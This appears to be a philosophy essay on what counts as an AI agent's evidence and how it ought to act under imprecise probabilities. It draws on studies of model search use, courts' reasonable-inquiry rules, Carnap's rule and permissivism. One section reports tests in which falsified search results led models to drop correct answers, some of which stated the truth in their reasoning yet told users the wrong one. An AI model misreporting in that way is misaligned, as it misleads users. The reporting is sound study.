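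This objection is weaker in Otto's case. He doesn't weigh whether to open his notebook, because looking in it is how he considers where to go, as remembering is for Inga. We can therefore count what an agent retrieves in the ordinary course of considering a question as its evidence, without counting everything it could retrieve if it decided to.

The database must also be reliable. If it sometimes returns another patient's record, about 98.3 percent of the records it returns must be the right ones before a result favouring A is enough to justify giving A. The system needs the same reliability from its own recollections. Otto's automatic acceptance of his notebook may show that he believes what it says, but it doesn't show how strongly a record's contents support a conclusion.

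### Four places to keep a fact

A system needs no search or tool call to get a document already in its context, so it is in a position to know what the document contains, though it may still fail to use it. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models did worse when a task required answers that contradicted what they had learned, except on tasks that needed little knowledge. E=K and Simion's account can differ on whether a line that a model overlooks is evidence.

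Many assistants also have a private store of notes from earlier conversations. In the standard design that *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes, software converts a new question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, finds the notes with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the context. Because the model doesn't have to decide anything, this store is the closest match to Otto's notebook. The system is in a position to know whatever the search returns, but a note the search misses is more like Sara's memory of rain.

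Such misses are common enough to matter. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that this kind of retrieval broke down under some conditions for every model tested, although summaries of past conversations held up throughout. Without memory, even Claude Opus 4.8 completed none of the tasks that depended on earlier information. *Beyond Similarity* describes the opposite failure, in which irrelevant or outdated notes can steer a model's answer. It therefore makes more sense to count individual notes as evidence than the whole store.

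If the system must decide whether to query a database, it is only in a position to *come to know* what the record contains. If an operator had software run the query whenever the system considered a prescription, the system's evidence would be different, even with the same model and records, because the system could act on the result without first thinking to ask for it.

On the open web, the system also has to know what to search for. It can type the words that would bring up the right page even if it doesn't know which words those are, just as it can type the prime factors that open the safe without knowing them. By Howard-Snyder's test of ability, the system is in a position to come to know a published fact only if the searches it would sensibly try are likely to find it.

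The table applies these distinctions to the drug case, assuming that a query takes two seconds and that the source is reliable. In the last row, the information is the published figure about the patient's rare condition, because a patient's test result would not normally be on the web.

| Where the information is | The system's position before it acts | Drug it ought to give with one second left | Drug it ought to give with an hour left |
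|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the context | To know | A | A |
| Store searched automatically | To know, if the search has returned the note | A | A |
| Database it must decide to query | To come to know | B | A, after querying |
| Open web | To come to know, if a sensible search would find the figure | B | A, after a successful search |

If the system has one second left, the database's reply would come too late. The verdicts for the case where it has an hour follow Kiesewetter's rule for later actions, so they assume that the system has decisive reason to check the database and does so.

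### When models search and when they refrain

Otto rarely acts without his notebook when it is relevant. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested whether language models use search in this way. They gave seven models 500 requests to describe people, places or other things that had come up in real conversations. Each model answered first without search, then with compulsory search, and then with the choice of whether to search. Another model scored the accuracy of the answers from 0 to 1. The best possible score comes from taking the better of the first two answers to each request. The table gives the results for four of the models, with the share of requests on which they searched in brackets.

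| Model | No search | Compulsory search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 searched about as often as it should have, but often on the wrong requests. The comparison with hindsight is somewhat biased against it, because its answers varied by chance and the best score always takes the luckier of two attempts. For GPT-OSS-120B, search improved 44 percent of the answers that were poor or middling without it, but worsened 32 percent of those that were already good.

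Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so a search engine that one model uses every time may go unused by another. Even a model that always searches may misuse what it finds.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested six open models on tasks of varying difficulty, some of which plainly needed a tool and others did not. The hardest knowledge questions were about invented people and events, which no model could have learned about in training. All six models tended to overuse tools. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models to use tools sparingly reduced necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones, and usually lowered accuracy more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

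A simple classifier did better. It read each model's internal states before the model began to answer. Given one task that the model failed without tools and one that it managed alone, the classifier rated the first as needing a tool more 89 to 96 percent of the time. Among tasks of the same difficulty, the figure was still at least 83 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude that models already know when they need a tool. That may be too strong, since a classifier can read a signal that the model doesn't use. But when the researchers used the classifier to start each response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the models made 38 percent fewer calls and lost only 1.7 percent in accuracy.

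Wu and colleagues also found that classifiers could predict whether a model needed help better than they could predict whether search would provide it. This makes sense because whether search helps depends on what it returns. A system may therefore be able to detect that it lacks a fact but not predict whether it is in a position to learn it.

Some questions have no answer to find. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as how many eggs tigers lay. Access to search raised the share of answerable questions the models answered correctly from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer from 54.7 to 47.7 percent.

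Six of the models declined to answer an unanswerable question only 16 to 20 percent of the time when every relevant document the search returned seemed to support an answer, but 89 to 99 percent of the time when every relevant document suggested that there was none. Documents that suggest a question has no answer are rare, because people seldom write down what nobody knows. So a model needs to treat a failed search as evidence. It can also give that evidence too much weight. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes models that gave up a correct remembered answer because a search found nothing.

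### When a search result contradicts what a model learned

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how readily models accept search results. They let 14 models search the web for answers to 418 factual questions but rewrote the results to support a wrong answer. On average, the models adopted the wrong answer 68.0 percent of the time when it was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They adopted made-up names and implausible figures 36.9 percent of the time, and answers to different questions 12.6 percent of the time.

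Some of this deference is sensible, since a model's memory may be out of date. But even on questions that a model had answered correctly without search in at least two of three attempts, it gave the plausible wrong answer 56.4 percent of the time. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II when given the altered results. In a smaller test of four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, false results displaced correct answers in 33 to 40 percent of cases.

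*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reports that when a tool's result conflicts with a model's memory, the model may favour either one, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues also found cases in which a model questioned a result in its thinking, and even stated the right answer, but gave the user the wrong one. Instructing models to verify results reduced the problem and largely preserved accuracy when the results were correct.

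These models show the automatic acceptance that Clark and Chalmers look for, which is a reason not to treat such acceptance as a mark of good evidence. On E=K, a false search result is never evidence, although the fact that the search returned it can be. A search can even reduce an agent's evidence. If a false result makes a model stop believing something it knew, the model no longer knows it, so under E=K it is no longer part of the model's evidence.

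### Reasonable inquiry and public documents

Courts have decided similar questions about people. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies that its contents are sound to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in *Gentry v. Thompson*, 2026). The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that this standard is objective, so an honest belief is not enough if the signer didn't make a reasonable inquiry.

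Lawyers have tested this standard by filing citations invented by AI, which a minute's search in a legal database would usually expose. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first prominent case, a brief cited seven court decisions that did not exist. EDRM's *Well-Reasoned "Hallucination" Analysis* (2026) reports a later ruling against a man who represented himself and admitted that he hadn't checked his AI-generated citations. The court concluded that he had not made a reasonable inquiry.

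In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The fine rested on a rule for appeals courts and on the court's inherent powers, though the order also cites the idea behind Rule 11 that people should "stop-and-think" before they file. The court had no reason to doubt that the lawyer first learned of the errors when the judges pointed them out, and it punished her for failing to check and for misleading answers afterwards. That supports separating the judgment that the truth about the citations was not part of her evidence from the judgment that she should have looked it up.

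The amount of checking that counts as reasonable can also grow. According to the ABA Journal, courts have begun to fault lawyers for missing invented citations in their opponents' filings, though usually without penalizing them.

United States patent law draws a wider boundary, because an earlier publication can defeat a patent even if the inventor never saw it. The courts count a document as public if interested people with ordinary skill in the field could find it with reasonable diligence. In *In re Hall* (1986), a single doctoral thesis in a German university library counted as public because the library had catalogued it. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), three undergraduate theses did not count because they were indexed only by the students' names, which nobody interested in the subject would have known to look up.

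The contrast between those two cases fits the open web well, because a page that no sensible query would find is hardly within reach. But the patent rule doesn't show that reachable documents are an agent's evidence. It is meant to settle what the public already has, so that nobody can monopolize it, and it implies no criticism of the inventor. Rule 11 is the better model because an account of what an agent ought to do has to guide or judge a choice.

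AI developers also publish documents that shape what people expect of their systems. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists a model's limited knowledge of the world or of its working context among the main causes of unsafe or unhelpful behaviour. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* leaves part of the checking to users, asking them to review the web sources Claude cites and not to rely on Claude alone. On Goldberg's view, a developer's promise that its model checks facts could entitle users to expect a search, much as a hospital's rule could.

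### Testing the boundary

Part of the dispute is empirical. As with recall, researchers could test models with choices like the one between the drugs instead of direct questions. They could place the same decisive fact in the model's context, in an automatically searched store, in a database or on the web. In another version, software could make the query for the model, to separate failures to search from failures to use the result. If a model consulted the database as routinely as it read its context, and gave less weight to unreliable records, there would be a good case for treating its queries as a kind of remembering. If it used the fact only when software fetched it, the database would be more like an outside reference that the model rarely consults.

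A convincing example could settle whether a fact counts as evidence *before* the agent deliberately queries it, though no experiment can. The example would have to show an agent that ought to act on a record it has never read and has no time to read. The drug case doesn't show this, because giving A without checking the result would be reckless even if the agent could look it up in a second.

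## Whether a body of evidence supports exactly one probability

Even when it is clear what an agent's evidence is, calculating expected value requires the probabilities that this evidence supports. Take a version of the AI drug case in which the system knows that its patient has the rare inherited condition, and that a study of 100 people with the condition found the first form of the enzyme in 99 of them. It has no other evidence about which form the patient has. The system ought to give drug A if the probability that the patient has the first form is above about 0.982, and drug B if it is lower. One respectable method of estimation gives 0.99, and another gives 0.98. If the evidence doesn't favour either method, it doesn't determine which drug the system ought to give.

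### Within one agent and between agents

Roger White's definition of uniqueness, which Titelbaum (2010) quotes in *Not Enough There There*, comes to this:

*Uniqueness: given an agent's total evidence, there is exactly one rational attitude it can take to any claim.*

Permissivism denies uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational attitude. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, point out that a defender of uniqueness can accept a range of probabilities as that attitude, rather than a single number.

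Uniqueness combines a claim about each agent with a claim about different agents. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, separates them by using the idea of a prior, the set of credences an agent has before it gets any evidence. Bayesians hold that credences should obey the probability axioms, and that an agent who learns E should raise or lower its credence in each claim to whatever its credence in that claim given E was before. An agent's prior and its total evidence then fix all its later credences, so the dispute is about which priors are rational. Apart from some technical exceptions, a Bayesian who accepts uniqueness is committed to both of these claims, and one who accepts both is committed to uniqueness:

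*Agent Uniqueness: for any agent, exactly one prior is permissible.*

*Permission Parity: the same priors are permissible for all agents.*

A permissivist can therefore hold that each agent has only one rational option but that the option differs between agents. Other permissivists also allow a single agent more than one rational option. *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020) defends a permissivism on which the same evidence permits a wide range of credences across different people but only a narrow range for any one person, and holds that both kinds of permissiveness are common.

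Hardly anyone thinks that every coherent prior is rational. If all you know about an event is that it has a 50 percent chance of happening, your credence in it should be 0.5, and as Meacham notes, that principle excludes many priors. The remaining dispute is between uniqueness and moderate permissivism, which allows several priors but not all.

### Carnap's rule for the next draw

Rudolf Carnap, who tried in the middle of the twentieth century to make probability a branch of logic, studied rules for predicting the next draw from an urn of unknown contents. His best-known family of rules is

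P(next draw is red) = (r + λ/k) / (n + λ)

Here *r* is the number of red draws so far, *n* is the total number of draws, *k* is the number of possible colours, and λ is a number no less than 0. In effect, the agent adds λ imaginary draws, split equally among the colours, to the real ones. With two colours and 8 red draws out of 10, the probability of red is 8/10 = 0.80 if λ is 0, 9/12 = 0.75 if λ is 2, and 13/20 = 0.65 if λ is 10.

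The same calculation applies to the enzyme study, with the two forms in place of the colours. The table also includes a study ten times as large with the same proportion.

| λ | Red after 8 in 10 | First form after 99 in 100 | Drug | First form after 990 in 1,000 | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.990 | A | 0.990 | A |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.980 | B | 0.989 | A |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.945 | B | 0.985 | A |

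With the small study, the system should give A if λ is below about 1.7 and B if it is higher. With the large study, it should give A for all three values of λ. More data often reduces such disagreements, but an agent has to act on the data it has.

Some values of λ look wrong. If λ is 0, an agent that has seen one red ball is certain that the next will be red. If λ is enormous, the agent hardly learns from experience. In between there are infinitely many values, and it is hard to see what in the evidence could choose one. Carnap worked out which value gives the smallest average squared error when a share *q* of the balls is red. For two colours, with each ball returned to the urn after it is drawn, this is

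λ = q(1 − q) / (q − ½)²

So a λ of 0 is best for an urn of a single colour, 2 is best if about 79 percent of the balls are red, and 10 is best if about 65 percent are. But *q* is what the agent is trying to find out. It could use the observed share, 0.8, in place of *q* and get a λ of about 1.8. That would be one more rule for turning draws into probabilities, and the draws give no reason to prefer it to the others.

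Experience with other urns can help, since a small λ would have worked well if nearly all of them held balls of one colour. But the agent then has to decide how similar this urn is to those and how quickly to generalize from them, which is the original problem at a higher level. Schoenfield (2014) concludes in *Permission to Believe* that Carnap's attempt to find principles that fix a single probability failed.

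### The choice of a language

Carnap's rule also depends on *k*, the number of colours. If λ is 2 and someone classifies the balls as red, blue or green instead of red or not red, the probability of red after the same ten draws is 0.72 instead of 0.75. Principles of indifference, which tell an agent to divide its credence equally among the possibilities when it has no reason to favour any, also give results that depend on how the agent describes the possibilities. If a factory makes cubes with edges of up to one metre, an agent that treats all edge lengths alike gives a probability of ½ to an edge of at most half a metre. If it treats all face areas alike, it gives the same cubes a probability of ¼, because their faces have at most a quarter of the maximum area. Meacham argues that every version of the principle is inconsistent, trivial or arbitrary.

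Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue" makes the difficulty more general. Call an emerald grue if someone observes it before 2050 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. If an agent has seen ten, and λ and *k* are both 2, Carnap's rule gives a probability of 11/12 that an emerald first observed after 2050 will be green. Applied to "grue", the rule gives the same probability that this emerald will be grue, and therefore blue. The emerald can't be both green and blue, and the two probabilities add up to more than 1, so someone has to specify which predicates the rule applies to.

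Titelbaum proves that this doesn't depend on the particular rule used. For any evidence and two hypotheses with no special logical connections among the three, some language rich enough to express them allows a swap of predicates that turns one hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence unchanged. A support relation that treats all predicates alike therefore can't favour either hypothesis. So if evidence ever supports a conclusion without entailing it, some properties must count for more than others before any evidence comes in. In Titelbaum's picture, evidence rules out some possible worlds but doesn't rank the rest.

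An agent can't learn from its evidence which properties are special, because it would first need to know what that evidence supports. A defender of uniqueness can best reply that reason alone reveals that green is a better property for predictions than grue. Titelbaum cannot show that this is impossible, but he doubts that anyone can complete the list of special properties. Predicates with odd, shifting definitions can be excellent for predictions. For example, "at home" applied to three different places during Titelbaum's graduate studies, yet one could reliably predict that he would be at home each night.

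The theorem shows that evidence *alone* doesn't settle a probability. It doesn't refute uniqueness, because all rational agents might be required to start with the same special properties. Permissivists can also count people who reason with "grue" as irrational while allowing several more sensible starting points.

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, seems at first to avoid choosing a list, because it takes in every pattern that a computer could produce. It gives a sequence of data *x* the weight

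M(x) = Σₚ 2^(−|p|)

where the sum covers all the programs *p* that make a given universal computer print something beginning with *x*, and |p| is a program's length in bits. Short programs count for most, so simple patterns start out more probable. But a program's length depends on the computer, much as the length of a description depends on the language.

Suppose that only two programs matter and both fit the data so far. One predicts that A is the cure and the other that C is. If the first is 7 bits shorter, the odds on A are 2⁷, or 128 to 1, which is enough to justify giving A. On another computer the difference might be only 5 bits. The odds would then be 32 to 1, below the 54 to 1 needed to justify giving A. For any two universal computers, there is a limit to how far their weights for the same data can differ, and the limit doesn't depend on the data. But it can be very large, so it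 doesn't help an agent that has only a small study and must treat a patient soon.

### Different standards and the belief pill

Schoenfield's case for permissivism starts from ordinary disagreement, such as Gideon Rosen's example of careful paleontologists who study the same evidence and disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Alvin Goldman observes that two people rarely share *all* their evidence. Schoenfield replies that the relevant evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that every paleontologist can read. If small differences in life experience counted too, a philosopher who had visited more grocery stores in Ohio might have relevant evidence that an expert lacked.

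Schoenfield holds that the paleontologists can differ because they have different epistemic standards, or ways of forming opinions from evidence. A Bayesian can think of a standard as a prior, and each value of λ is a simple example. Uniqueness would also require many unexplained facts. For example, there would have to be an exact minimum number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that justifies believing that all ravens are black.

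Dogramaci and Horowitz answer that permissivists have to explain where the permitted range begins and ends, which seems no easier. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* likewise argues that permissivists must explain why some cases are permissive and others aren't, and that appeals to vagueness or ignorance don't explain this. This is a fair reply to the ravens example, but it leaves uniqueness with as many unexplained facts as before, so at best the two views are equally good.

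White argues for uniqueness more directly. One of his arguments is that the evidence in a trial can't support both the defendant's guilt and his innocence. Meacham replies that support depends on an agent's background beliefs as well as its evidence. A red light supports the claim that a machine is working for someone who thinks the light means "working", and supports the opposite for someone who thinks it means "broken". The evidence never supports both claims relative to a single prior.

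Another argument against permissivism is that it makes beliefs arbitrary. White imagines two pills, one that would make a juror believe the defendant is guilty and one that would make her believe he is innocent. If both beliefs are rational on the evidence, taking a pill at random would apparently be as good a way to reach the truth as studying the evidence, which is absurd.

Schoenfield replies that the juror regards her own standards as a better guide to the truth than the alternatives. Suppose she expects to be right four times in five when she uses them. A pill that gave her a belief at random would make her right only half the time, so she has good reason to refuse it. She should also refuse a pill that changed her standards, because she doesn't now expect the new ones to be as accurate. She can't defend her standards without relying on them, but a defender of uniqueness has the same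 problem.

The reply explains why the juror shouldn't take the pill, but it is a less satisfying account of her attitude to a colleague with other standards. She must call the colleague's opinion fully rational and also expect it to be wrong in most of the cases where they disagree. Meacham answers White that rational people can be far from the truth on either view. Even if only one prior were rational, it would sometimes lead an agent with misleading evidence to a confident mistake.

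Permissivism also doesn't allow agents to change their minds at will. Meacham points out that a Bayesian who switches from one permitted credence to another without new evidence breaks the rule for updating. So if a language model reports 0.99 in one run and 0.98 in the next only because the software sampled different words, it is inconsistent even though each figure is permissible.

### Caution about being wrong

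Thomas Kelly suggests, without fully endorsing the idea, that people with the same evidence may also reasonably disagree because they weigh two goals differently. William James wrote that people want both to believe truths and to avoid errors, and these goals conflict. In a case that Horowitz adapts from Kelly in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, two people have the same evidence about an election. The one who cares more about believing truths has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the one who cares more about avoiding errors has a credence of 0.6. Both seem reasonable, just as two diners can reasonably order different dishes.

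Horowitz argues that the comparison fails for credences. The usual way to measure their accuracy is with a scoring rule, which penalizes a credence according to its distance from the truth. Under a common rule, a credence *c* costs (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false. For someone whose evidence supports 0.6, the expected penalty is

0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c²

which is 0.24 at *c* = 0.6 and 0.25 at *c* = 0.7. The minimum is at 0.6. Other rules punish large errors more or less severely, but the ones that theorists usually accept, called strictly proper, are all built so that an agent does best by its own lights with the credence it already has. Caring differently about the two goals therefore doesn't move anyone from 0.6 to 0.7.

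A person's caution might still affect her prior. An agent with a λ of 10 is more cautious about extreme predictions than an agent with a λ of 2. But then their different priors explain the disagreement, and we still need an argument that both priors are rational. Horowitz doubts that James's two goals can provide one.

### The use of shared standards

Dogramaci and Horowitz argue for uniqueness by asking why people call each other rational or irrational. Criticizing conspiracy theorists and praising careful thinkers presumably serves some purpose, and they suggest that it spreads a single set of reliable rules for reasoning. If a colleague reasons by the same rules as you, you can accept her conclusion as the one you would have reached from her evidence. People can then divide up the work of gathering and assessing evidence without checking everyone else's track record. Promoting reliability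 isn't the only purpose, because people also criticize a clairvoyant whose hunches are always right but who has no reason to trust them.

Carnap's rule shows the benefit of using the same λ. Suppose a colleague makes ten draws and tells you only that the probability of red is 0.65. If she used a λ of 10, she saw eight red balls. If you assume she used your λ of 2, you will infer that she saw about seven. She could tell you the draws themselves, but people can't remember or pass on all the evidence behind their opinions.

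One objection is that a loose standard would be easier to enforce, just as a rule requiring khaki trousers is easier to enforce than one requiring a particular model. Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that high standards are often worth having even if few people meet them. For example, teachers who grade strictly get better essays, although almost nobody earns the top mark. Another objection is that a permissivist could trust only people who share her standards while still calling some outsiders rational. They reply that it is then unclear why she should praise the outsiders.

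The argument gives good reason to share a standard, but it doesn't show that the evidence determines which one. Everyone in a country benefits from driving on the same side of the road, but it wouldn't be irrational for a country to choose the other side. The same is true of the ordinary norms of reasoning that Carr describes. Dogramaci and Horowitz say that our standards are better because they recommend the most accurate beliefs, but a community with a different λ would say the same of its own.

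### Credences at the edge of the range

Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, argues that permissivism undermines itself. Matt and Abby are jurors with the same evidence, which supposedly permits any credence in the defendant's guilt from 0.3 to 0.7. Matt can't tell exactly where the range ends, just as he can't judge a distant tree's height to the inch. For all he knows, the lower limit is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

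| Lower limit | Is a credence of 0.3 rational? | Is a credence of 0.4 rational? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | No | Yes |

A credence of 0.4 is rational in every case that Matt takes seriously, but 0.3 is irrational in some of them. Schultheis holds that it is irrational to adopt a credence that might be irrational when you know of one that is certainly rational. So it is irrational for Matt to adopt 0.3, although the range was supposed to permit it. The same reasoning applies at the upper edge and to any other range of this kind. Uniqueness avoids this problem. If the only rational credence is 0.5 and Matt knows only that it is near 0.5, no credence is certain to be rational, so none is safer than 0.5.

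A permissivist who accepts Agent Uniqueness can reply that if Matt's own standards yield 0.3, then 0.4 may be rational for Abby but is not safer for Matt. By moving to 0.4, he would abandon the credence he expects to be most accurate. This reply works as long as Matt is sure his standards are reasonable. If he suspects they are slightly too extreme, he has some reason to move towards the middle.

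Schultheis also concedes that the argument doesn't apply to a range so narrow that Matt isn't sure that any particular credence in it is rational. If he can be wrong by 0.1 about each limit, the argument doesn't rule out a range less than 0.2 wide. A range that narrow can still affect what an agent should do, since in the drug case the system should give a different drug at 0.98 than at 0.99.

### From permitted credences to permitted acts

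White also applies the argument to action. Suppose the permitted range is just wide enough to include both a juror's strong conviction that the defendant is a murderer and a degree of doubt that would call for acquittal. A vote to acquit would then match a rational opinion, so it seems that she could cast one even though she is confident that he is guilty, which would be grossly irresponsible.

Meacham replies that the argument uses two incompatible accounts of what an agent may do. If a juror ought to maximize expected value by her *own* credences, she must vote to convict, even if other credences were permitted. She would be free to acquit only if credences she was permitted to have, but doesn't, could also justify her act, and a permissivist needn't accept that.

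A drawback of this reply is that the probabilities in the formula for the evidence-relative ought would depend on the agent's standards as well as its evidence. Given the small enzyme study, a system with a λ of 0 ought to give A, and one with a λ of 2 ought to give B to the same patient. This still differs from the belief-relative ought, because an agent that had unreasonable standards, or misapplied its own, would be doing the wrong thing. But "what the evidence supports" is incomplete until someone specifies a standard.

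### Equally good approximations

Uniqueness might hold for an ideal reasoner but fail for a bounded agent. Titelbaum allows for a mild version of this, in which ordinary people can make a few mistakes and still count as rational, but this only excuses error. A more interesting possibility is that an agent with limited computing power has several methods of approximating the ideal answer, none better than the others.

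No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will eventually print the data. An agent has to approximate the prior by running some programs for a limited time, and it must choose which to run first. Logical induction leaves similar freedom, since many markets satisfy its criterion and their prices can differ widely on any given day.

Suppose that a complete analysis of a patient's family tree would give a probability of 0.985 that A is the cure, but the system has time for only 1,000 random simulations. The share of simulations that favour A will vary by chance, and about 18 percent of the time it will fall below the threshold for giving A. Two systems with the same data, each using its time as well as it could, might therefore get 0.980 and 0.988, and the first would give B while the second would give A.

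A defender of uniqueness can say that these systems no longer have the same evidence, because each has the results of its own simulations, which are like readings from an instrument. If they shared their results, both would arrive at 0.984 and give A. This seems right, and it explains away many apparent cases of permissivism that arise from limited computation.

Treating steps of reasoning as instrument readings can't eliminate every case in which the evidence permits more than one probability, because an agent can't treat every step that way. At some point it has to go directly from evidence to a credence by a rule it doesn't assess. Two such rules might take the same amount of computation and be equally accurate over the cases the agent meets, yet give different answers in a particular case. Even if an ideal reasoner would settle on one number, the agent can't use that fact, because it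 doesn't have time to find the number.

This kind of permissivism is often harmless. When two good approximations fall close together on either side of a threshold, the acts they recommend usually have similar expected values. At a probability of 0.985, A is worth 83.5 points and B is worth 80, so a system that gives B loses 3.5 points. The loss is more serious if the approximations are far apart.

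### What would decide the matter

Uniqueness would be established for ideal reasoners if someone derived one prior from principles that don't already favour a language, a computer or a value of λ. Titelbaum's theorem shows that such principles would have to explain, without appealing to evidence, why some properties are special. Accuracy alone can't single out a prior, because each λ does best in some urns, and averaging its performance over all urns requires deciding how likely each urn is, which already means choosing a prior. Meacham makes the same point about weighing accuracy across possible worlds. Until someone produces such a derivation, moderate permissivism seems better supported, although it still lacks a good account of where the permitted range ends.

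Experiments could settle much of this question for bounded agents. Researchers could give several methods the same data and the same amount of computation, then test them on many problems whose answers are known. If one method were consistently more accurate, agents that could use it would have no good reason to prefer another. If several methods were equally accurate overall but gave different probabilities for individual cases, and no combination of them was more accurate with the same amount of computation, a bounded agent could rationally use any of them.

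## What the agent ought to do when its evidence supports a range of probabilities

Suppose that in the AI drug case, the system's evidence allows any probability from 0.97 to 0.99 that drug A is the cure. The small enzyme study supports this range if every λ from 0 to about 4.3 is reasonable in Carnap's rule. At 0.97, A has an expected value of 67, so drug B is better, since it is worth 80 at any probability. At 0.99, A is worth 89 and is better than B. Drug C is far worse than both throughout the range.

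The system may be free to give either A or B, or it may be required to give B because B is the cautious choice. There may be no definite answer about which it should give, or the answer may depend on the system's own credence.

### Balance, weight and specificity

An imprecise probability is a set or range of probabilities used when the evidence does not fix one number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, statisticians, psychologists and economists use such models. The philosopher James Joyce explains why evidence might support a range by distinguishing its balance, weight and specificity. Balance is how strongly the evidence favours a claim over its denial, weight is how much relevant evidence there is, and specificity is how sharply the evidence distinguishes the claim from the alternatives.

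On Joyce's view, the balance of the evidence affects how high a credence should be, its weight affects how firmly the credence should resist new evidence, and its specificity affects how narrow the credence's range should be. One head in two tosses of a coin and twenty heads in forty have the same balance but different weights. If λ is 2, both give the next toss a probability of 0.5 of landing heads, but one more head raises the probability to 0.6 after the two tosses and only to 0.51 after the forty. If a registry of 10,000 patients records only that "97 to 99 percent" have the first form of the enzyme, the evidence has a lot of weight and favours A, but it is not specific enough to choose a drug.

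*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) gives examples that separate weight from specificity. Most people have almost no evidence about whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even, but their credence should clearly be very close to 0.5. In another example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence gives no reason to prefer 18 percent to 54 or 91 as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Joyce holds that the right response to such evidence is to "refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". This problem differs from a calculation that a bounded agent has no time to finish, because a faster computer wouldn't solve it.

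More data can narrow the range, as the enzyme study of 1,000 people would, so a system with time to look for a larger study may have good reason to do so.

### Rules for choosing with a range

Isaac Levi proposed a permissive rule:

*Levi's rule: an agent may do an act only if the act has the greatest expected value at some probability in the range, and it also passes any further test that the agent's values impose.*

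The system may then give A, which is best if the probability is 0.99, or B, which is best if it is 0.97, but not C. A further test might rule out any option that carries a risk of death, which would leave only B.

Peter Walley favoured a looser rule, which excludes an act only if a single alternative is better at every probability in the range. Suppose a fourth drug were worth 75 at 0.97 and 83 at 0.99. Levi's rule excludes it because it is never the best choice, but Walley's rule allows it because it beats A at one end of the range and B at the other. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, defends the general idea behind such rules, that under severe uncertainty rationality may do no more than rule out some options.

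The maximin rule is stricter:

*Maximin: choose the act whose lowest expected value across the range is highest.*

A's lowest value is 67 and B's is 80, so maximin requires the system to give B. This seems sensible here, but the rule can be too cautious. If the range ran from 0.9817 to 0.999, A's value would run from 79.9 to 98.9. Maximin would still require B, because A's lowest value would be about a tenth of a point below B's.

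Someone who thinks there is no definite answer can treat "the probability on this evidence" as a vague expression, like "tall". On this view, the system definitely ought not to give C, but it is indefinite whether giving A is wrong. Under Levi's rule, by contrast, giving A is definitely not wrong. Treating the expression as vague may describe the evidence accurately, but an agent that has to choose still needs another rule.

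If what the agent ought to do depends on its own credence, as Meacham's reply to White suggests, two systems with the same evidence but different credences may have to give different drugs. Of these views, only this one always determines what the agent ought to do without favouring caution.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with a range of probabilities is acceptable, and that perfectly rational agents therefore have precise credences. In his example, someone offers an agent two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other. The agent knows about both bets in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather between them. Its evidence supports any probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.8.

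| Choice | Result if it rains | Result if it stays dry | Expected value at 0.1 | Expected value at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take only the bet against rain | −10 | 15 | 12.5 | −5 |
| Take only the bet on rain | 15 | −10 | −7.5 | 10 |
| Take both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing both bets is worse than taking both, whether or not it rains. An agent with a precise credence never refuses both, because the bet against rain is attractive at any credence in rain below 0.6 and the bet on rain is attractive at any credence above 0.4. But when the agent with a range of probabilities considers each bet separately, Levi's rule allows it to refuse both, and maximin requires it to, because each bet's lowest expected value is negative.

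Levi accepted that refusing both can be rational. Elga finds this implausible but has no further argument against it.

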